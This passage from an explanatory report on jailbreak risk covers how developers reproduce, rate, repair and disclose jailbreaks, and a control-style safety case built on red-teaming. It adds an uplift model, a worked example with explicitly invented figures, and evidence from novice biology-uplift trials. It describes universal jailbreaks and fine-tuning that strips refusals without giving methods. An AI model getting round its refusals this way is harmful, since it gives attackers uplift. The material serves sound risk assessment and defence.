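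A rating can also rise without any change in the model. A secret jailbreak that scores 0 for discoverability gets the full score the day someone posts it online, so every rating needs a date and a stated condition for reviewing it.

### Where researchers can report

A developer can't rate a jailbreak that nobody reports to it. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave and his co-authors say that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release, so he has better contacts than most researchers. Even so, he and his co-authors describe an uneven experience in which developers listen but dispute how severe a finding is, decide by themselves when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act.

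The criticism comes from people whose organisation finds jailbreaks for a living, and a developer could reasonably answer that it gets many unimportant reports. But the complaint about severity fits the Fable 5 case well. A researcher who thinks a developer is ignoring a serious finding can publish it or take it to the government. Publishing makes it available to low-effort misusers, and in the Fable 5 case, going to the government led to a shutdown for everybody.

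Anthropic has conceded part of the point, saying in a statement quoted by Constellation Research that the industry needs a consistent way to assess and fix jailbreaks. Anthropic also opened a programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. Gleave and his co-authors give the programme some credit but see limits to it. A shared rating would help with disputes over severity, since both sides could compare scores on each axis. But it wouldn't commit a developer to a deadline, so a developer that wants researchers' trust should publish a deadline for each severity level, such as three days for a high rating, and report how often it meets them.

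### From report to corrected claim

CNAS proposes that the government receive reports, reproduce them, test variants on different companies' models, assess the risk, share information between agencies and decide what to disclose. Developers need a similar routine, whether or not the government adopts one.

1. Reproduce the jailbreak. The reporter should supply the exact input, the replies, the date and the type of account, since a verbal description gives the developer nothing to run again. The developer should then try it many times. A jailbreak that works 20% of the time will fail ten times in a row in about 11% of tests, so ten failures don't show that the reporter was wrong.

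2. Test variants. The developer should reword the jailbreak, try it on other requests, and see whether it survives long conversations and agent tasks. For a cyber jailbreak, the requests should include flaws that ordinary scanners find and flaws that they miss. CNAS's idea of testing other companies' models is also important here, because it shows both what attackers can already get elsewhere and who else needs to make a repair.

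3. Rate it. At least two people should score it separately, including one from outside the team that built the safeguard. They should record which tools they used as the baseline. If they disagree about capability gain, they should run more tests before averaging their scores, because the difference between 0 and 1 decides whether the other axes count at all.

4. Repair it. A developer that can't fix the jailbreak immediately can send the affected kind of request to an older model, or restrict it to verified customers. Either would have been less costly than taking Fable 5 away from everyone for 19 days, provided that the temporary measure also blocked variants.

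5. Test again. The figure of over 99% for Fable 5's new classifier covers the technique in Amazon's report, so it is weak evidence about a modified version. The best person to look for one is the original finder, who already knows how the first version worked. The developer should also repeat its over-refusal tests, because a repair that blocks the jailbreak by blocking most security questions has moved the cost to benign users.

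6. Decide what to publish. The developer can announce the jailbreak's existence, rating and dates quickly without helping attackers. It should hold back the method until the repair has survived retesting and other affected developers have made their own. In ordinary software security, publishing a flaw helps defenders, because they learn what to fix. With a hosted model only the developer can make the repair, so the public gains less from seeing a working prompt. Outside researchers still need enough detail, at least in private, to check the developer's rating. If the method also works on an open model, the copies that people have already downloaded will stay vulnerable.

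7. Correct the public claim. Suppose a developer has promised that public jailbreaks succeed less than 1% of the time, and someone posts one that works on 30% of cyber requests. The developer should withdraw the promise that day, whatever it thinks of the jailbreak's severity, because the promise was about how often attacks succeed and not about how much they help. After the repair it could write: "Our claim about public cyber jailbreaks was false from 3 to 5 December. We rated the jailbreak medium, blocked it on 5 December, and the person who found it needed 30 more hours to find another. The claim for our other 11 subjects has not changed." The old claim should stay online with its dates, so that a customer who relied on it on 4 December can see that it was wrong.

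## Combining the tiers into one decision

A developer that has measured protection against each tier still has to decide whether to release the model to everyone, restrict it to some customers or withhold it. If 40% of skilled jailbreakers get past the refusals, that could be tolerable when there are a hundred of them but unacceptable when there are a hundred thousand. The developer therefore has to use the measurements to estimate harm and compare the estimate with a limit chosen in advance.

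The usual format for such an argument is a safety case, which Britain's Ministry of Defence defines as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model can't help enough to matter. In a control case, the developer accepts that the model has dangerous abilities and argues that the safeguards contain them. Trying the inability case first makes sense because it covers every tier, including people who hold the weights.

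### From red-teaming to a threshold

Clymer and colleagues work through a control case for a hypothetical developer, who must show that the expected harm from an AI assistant stays below a threshold $T$, measured for example in deaths or dollars a year. Their first premise, which rests on expert judgement, is that the assistant can add serious risk only by helping novices along one route to harm. The rest of the argument has six steps.

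1. Write the requests. Specialists in the threat write a set of questions that a novice on that route would need answered.

2. Red-team the safeguards. Testers try to get answers to as many of the questions as they can, in any order. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the assistant without safeguards), and the testers see their scores and can try again. Real novices have no grader and can't start with the easiest questions, so the test should flatter the attacker.

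3. Estimate the effort. Each tester produces a curve of questions answered against time spent. Banning testers would interrupt the search, so the developer tells them when they would have lost an account and adds time to their score. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. If that took 12 hours, five bans would add 60 hours.

4. Feed the effort into an uplift model. Let $p_{\text{pre}}(t)$ be the chance that a novice succeeds after time $t$ with an unguarded assistant, $Q$ the number of questions asked per day, and $E(r)$ the extra time needed to get $r$ questions past the safeguards. Then

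$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

Safeguards delay novices who keep going, but those novices eventually reach the same chance of success. Suppose 90 answers give a novice a 10% chance, and collecting them takes 30 days without safeguards and 90 days with them. If 40% of novices would keep going for 30 days but only 5% for 90, the safeguards cut the number who collect all the answers by a factor of eight.

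5. Compare the risk with the threshold. With $a$ attempts a year, harm $D$ per success and $f(t)$ describing how long people are willing to spend, the expected yearly harm is

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

The developer calculates $R$ with the guarded assistant and with no assistant. The difference is the uplift, and it has to stay below $T$.

6. Keep watching after release. Testers go on searching for jailbreaks, including on social media and black markets. If the estimate is heading for the threshold, the developer has a month to act.

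Clymer and colleagues checked the one-month limit with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats every safeguard. Risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices need time to make use of the answers. A harm that someone could cause within days would leave no such margin, and they don't solve that case. They call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters and admit that some of its assumptions are false, such as a fixed number of attempts a year, when a more helpful assistant might tempt more people to try.

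The premise that only novices matter seems weaker for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, because professional criminals can also use a model's help. A decision about a general-purpose chatbot therefore has to add up the effects across all the tiers.

### A worked example with invented inputs

Every number in this example is invented. A developer is considering whether to release a model that could help people carry out damaging cyberattacks on businesses. Each successful attack costs its victim \$1 million, and the developer won't accept more than \$10 million a year in extra damage, or ten extra attacks. For each tier,

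$$\text{extra attacks} = N \times s \times q \times u$$

where $N$ is the number of people, $s$ is the share who try to get this help in a year, $q$ is the chance that they get it, and $u$ is the uplift, expressed as a rise in their chance of carrying out an attack.

| Tier | People ($N$) | Share who try ($s$) | Chance of getting help ($q$) | Uplift from a success ($u$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign users | 50,000,000 | 0% | – | – |
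| Boundary-pushers | 500,000 | 10% | 5% | 0.001 points |
| Low-effort misusers | 100,000 | 10% | 0.25% | 1 point |
| Skilled jailbreakers | 400 | 25% | 40% | 5 points |
| Fine-tuning customers | 2,000 | 0.5% | 50% | 4 points |
| Weight holders (thieves) | 20 groups | 10% | 1% | 20 points |

The uplift for boundary-pushers is small because they plan no attack, though someone else might use what they find. The chance of getting help accounts for refusals, classifiers and account bans together. The next table gives the extra attacks per year in four situations.

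| Tier | Hosted, with refusals | Hosted, answers everything | Hosted, universal jailbreak public all year | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary-pushers | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Low-effort misusers | 0.25 | 100 | 50 | 80 |
| Skilled jailbreakers | 2.00 | 5.00 | 4.50 | 5.00 |
| Fine-tuning customers | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Weight holders | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | 0.40 |
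| Total | 2.5 | 105.9 | 55.1 | 86.1 |

With its refusals, the hosted model adds about 2.5 attacks a year, well below the limit of ten. If it answered everything, it would add about 106. Nearly all of the difference comes from low-effort misusers, who are numerous and easy to stop.

Benign users add no attacks, but the safeguards can wrongly block them. If the classifiers do this to 1% of benign users at least once a year, that is 500,000 people, and the attack total doesn't reflect the harm to them. A developer choosing between two sets of safeguards that both stay under ten attacks should prefer the one that blocks fewer benign users.

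### When a jailbreak becomes public

The third situation assumes that a public jailbreak works for half of the curious and low-effort users who try, and 90% of the skilled jailbreakers and fine-tuning customers. If it lasted all year, the model would add about 55 attacks. A developer that repairs it after $d$ days can expect

$$2.5 + (55.1 - 2.5) \times \frac{d}{365}$$

extra attacks that year. Thirty days gives 6.8, which is still acceptable, but two such jailbreaks in the same year give 11.1. The developer can therefore afford about 52 days a year with a universal jailbreak in public. This is a more useful commitment than a promise to respond quickly, since outsiders can count the days.

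The formula assumes everyone knows about the jailbreak from its first day, which overstates the harm from a short exposure. But it also assumes attacks are spread evenly over the year, which could understate the harm, because people who save the answers could attack after the repair.

### The same model with open weights

For the open release, the example assumes that 80% of the low-effort misusers who try would find and run a copy with its refusals removed, and that everyone in the last three tiers would succeed. The total is 86 attacks a year, more than eight times the limit.

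Step 6 of the safety case would also fail, because nobody can recall the files and so the developer can't shorten the exposure. The argument for the hosted model would therefore fail here even if the estimate of 86 is too high. Clymer and colleagues leave open-weight releases out of their case. The AI Security Institute mentions another kind of argument that could apply to them, that society can prepare for the new capability, for instance by hardening critical infrastructure against cyberattacks. In the example, that would mean lowering the uplift or the damage per attack, and the developer would need evidence that potential victims had already prepared.

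An open release could become acceptable later if people could already download an equally capable model, because this one would then add little. If that reduced every uplift figure by 95%, the open release would add 4.3 attacks a year, which is below the limit, and the hosted release would add 0.1. Refusals would no longer matter much to the decision, because the people they stopped could use the other model.

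On these numbers, the developer should release the hosted model, promise to keep public exposure under 52 days a year in total, and keep the weights private. If it wanted a larger margin, it could restrict the most useful cyber capabilities to verified customers. If that lowered the public model's uplift for skilled jailbreakers from five points to one, the total would fall from 2.5 attacks to 0.9. Closing the fine-tuning service would lower the total by only 0.2. If the developer couldn't fix jailbreaks fast enough to stay under the 52-day limit, it should withhold the model until it could.

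### Which inputs decide the answer

Skilled jailbreakers account for about 80% of the attacks expected with the hosted model. The estimate assumes that 100 of them try each year, and it would stay under ten attacks until about 475 did. It is much less sensitive to low-effort misusers' chance of getting help, which could rise from 0.25% to nearly 8% before the estimate reached ten. A developer that spent a year cutting that chance to 0.05% would prevent 0.2 attacks, while halving the skilled jailbreakers' chance would prevent one.

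This reverses once the refusals fail for everybody. With a public jailbreak, low-effort misusers cause 50 of the 55 attacks, and the most important factor is how many days pass before the jailbreak is fixed. With open weights, the result depends on the uplift to those misusers. The release would stay under the limit only if fewer than about one in 2,000 of them carried out an attack because of the model. A worst-case test of the altered model, like the one OpenAI ran before releasing gpt-oss, gives some evidence about that fraction, although it doesn't test the misusers themselves.

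Uplift is a factor in every row, so an error in estimating it affects the whole table. If the true uplift is four times the estimate in every tier, the hosted model reaches the limit even when all its refusals work.

### How weak the inputs are

A developer can measure the chance of getting help, but the number of people, the share who try and the uplift are mostly guesses. If each of these four inputs could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and the errors are independent, the product of the inputs could be wrong by a factor of about $3^{\sqrt{4}} = 9$. The estimate of two attacks a year from skilled jailbreakers could then be anywhere from 0.2 to 18, so the same evidence would support either releasing the model or withholding it.

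Cybersecurity specialists disagree in a similar way. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cyberattacks from the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage. For one of the models, nine experts estimated how AI would change these quantities, discussed their differences and estimated again. Their answers varied far more on numbers of attackers, attempts and damage than on probabilities, and varied more as the AI's assumed ability rose. In seven of the nine models, the AI of the time appeared to have already increased the risk, but there was no consistent pattern in whether it helped weak or strong attackers more. The worked example assumes that skilled jailbreakers get five times the uplift of low-effort misusers, but the reverse could easily be true.

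Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, which they publish to help experts identify points of disagreement. The worked example has the same use. Two people arguing about whether to release a model may find that they agree about its refusals but disagree about how many criminals there are.

For biological weapons, the inputs are weaker still, because nobody has past cases to count. In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues (2026) have to reason from hypothetical scenarios. Forecasters can estimate the risk, but their estimates are opinions. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median estimate from 46 specialists was a 0.3% yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities. Expected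 deaths would rise from 300 to 1,500 a year. According to *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, a summary of the same research, the specialists' estimates fell back close to the original level when they were asked to assume safeguards on the models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA. The summary doesn't separate the effects of these two measures, so a developer can't credit its refusals with the whole reduction.

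### What novices achieved in a laboratory

The best evidence on uplift in biology comes from a randomised trial that the non-profit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They gave 76 participants the internet with AI tools blocked, and the other 77 the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. For eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on harmless tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus.

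The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. In a safety case, each percentage would be one point, at 156 hours of work, on a curve of success rate against time.

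But there were so few successes that, as Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* acknowledges, one or two lucky participants could swing the result. Two more successes in the language model group would have put it ahead, at 7.8%. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

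Other measures slightly favoured the language models. In the cell task, 68.8% of the language model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The language model group also did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. A pooled analysis of all the tasks, designed after the trial, estimated that language models multiplied the chance of completing the core sequence by 1.32, with a plausible range from 0.69 to 2.35. Applied to the internet group's 6.6% completion rate, that range runs from a loss of two percentage points to a gain of nine, and a developer could defend almost any value of $u$ in between.

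The trial also measured how much help novices got from the models, which may be less than the models could provide. Participants who used the models more did no better at the cell task, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* describes a similar shortfall on a written virology troubleshooting test. The latest models score 55% to 61% alone, while novices using language models scored 28% in another study.

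### Why the models didn't help more

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on manual skill that text can't teach. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that bad advice was also to blame. Their team from SecureBio and RAND read the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models, focusing on the DNA task. Participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA and method for joining them, which they could do entirely on a computer.

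The original analysis counted 56 people in the language model group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 completed the task, so about four in five seemed to have failed at the lab work. But many had also requested wrong pieces and then used those instead. Rodriguez and colleagues counted 27 people who used a wrong combination in their last attempt and four more who used the wrong method, leaving 29 who could have succeeded. Twelve of 29 is 41%, about twice the 21% from the original count.

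The 41% could overstate bench skill, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more able in other ways. Rodriguez and colleagues call it an upper figure and say nobody can know whether the others would have failed later. Still, some of the barrier in 2025 came from the models' mistakes, which developers can fix.

They report that 2026 models no longer make these mistakes and handle badly written prompts better, so a new trial could find more uplift. This is evidence that the advice has improved, but it doesn't establish that novices with that advice would finish the bench work, or how many would.

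The trial doesn't settle the question for 2026 models either, because nobody in it used one. In reflections published by METR (2026), a researcher who worked on the trial treats its result as a snapshot of mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate. The trial also left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the steps into one project, which a real attacker would have to manage. Better advice could make uplift higher today than in the trial, but whether it is 1.5 times or five times is unknown. Even a good estimate of laboratory uplift wouldn't translate directly into risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged a human-caused outbreak only twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift.

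### The protection statement

A developer can publish what it measured without claiming to know more. The statement below does this for the invented hosted model, here called Example-1. Each sentence includes its own date, version and conditions because people will quote the sentences separately. "Help" means usable help with a cyberattack.

| Tier | Statement |
|---|---|
| Benign users | Between 1 and 12 December 2026, Example-1 version 3.2, with its classifiers running, declined 4 of 6,000 permitted questions written by nurses, teachers and network administrators. |
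| Boundary-pushers | On 3 December 2026, 15 of 300 paid volunteers who spent an evening with version 3.2, choosing their own requests, got help. |
| Low-effort misusers | Between 1 and 5 December 2026, 5 of 2,000 test sessions that imitated how often refused users try again got help from version 3.2, and we expect about half to succeed while a universal jailbreak is public. |
| Skilled jailbreakers | By 10 December 2026, two of five outside specialists with 200 hours and \$20,000 each had found a universal cyber jailbreak for version 3.2, the faster in 90 hours. |
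| Fine-tuning customers | By 10 December 2026, five of ten testers with ordinary customer accounts had trained a copy of version 3.2 that gave help despite our classifiers, so customers should test any copy before they publish it. |
| Weight holders | As of 12 December 2026, we have not published the weights of version 3.2, and its refusals would not protect against anyone who stole them. |

Alongside these sentences, the developer should publish its estimate of 2.5 extra attacks a year, the range around it, and the guesses about numbers of people and uplift used to calculate it. It should also say that the statement no longer applies after a new version, more than 52 days of public exposure, or evidence that the model helps attackers more than the developer assumed.

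A protection statement that was right when written can later mislead. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, took 50 widely cited claims about language models and repeated the experiments behind them on 20 newer models. By September 2026, 44% of the effects had largely disappeared and another 34% had weakened considerably. Susceptibility to jailbreaks was among the weakened effects, so a protection statement from 2025 could now underestimate how well refusals hold up. It could also greatly underestimate what an attacker gains from a successful jailbreak.

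Three overclaims are easy to make from the same evidence.

| Overclaim | Correction |
|---|---|
| "Our refusals cut the risk of misuse by 98%." | The estimated cut is 98% for the hosted model while no universal jailbreak is public. It falls to 48% while one is, and to 19% if we publish the weights. |
| "The open version has the same safety training, so it is as safe as the hosted one." | The open version starts with the same refusals, but anyone can remove them and we can't repair copies. We judge its safety by what it can do without them. |
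| "A randomised trial showed that AI doesn't help novices make viruses." | In a 2025 trial with 153 people, mid-2025 models made no significant difference to how many completed a harmless stand-in for the work. The trial was too small to rule out a doubling, and no published trial has repeated it with 2026 models. |
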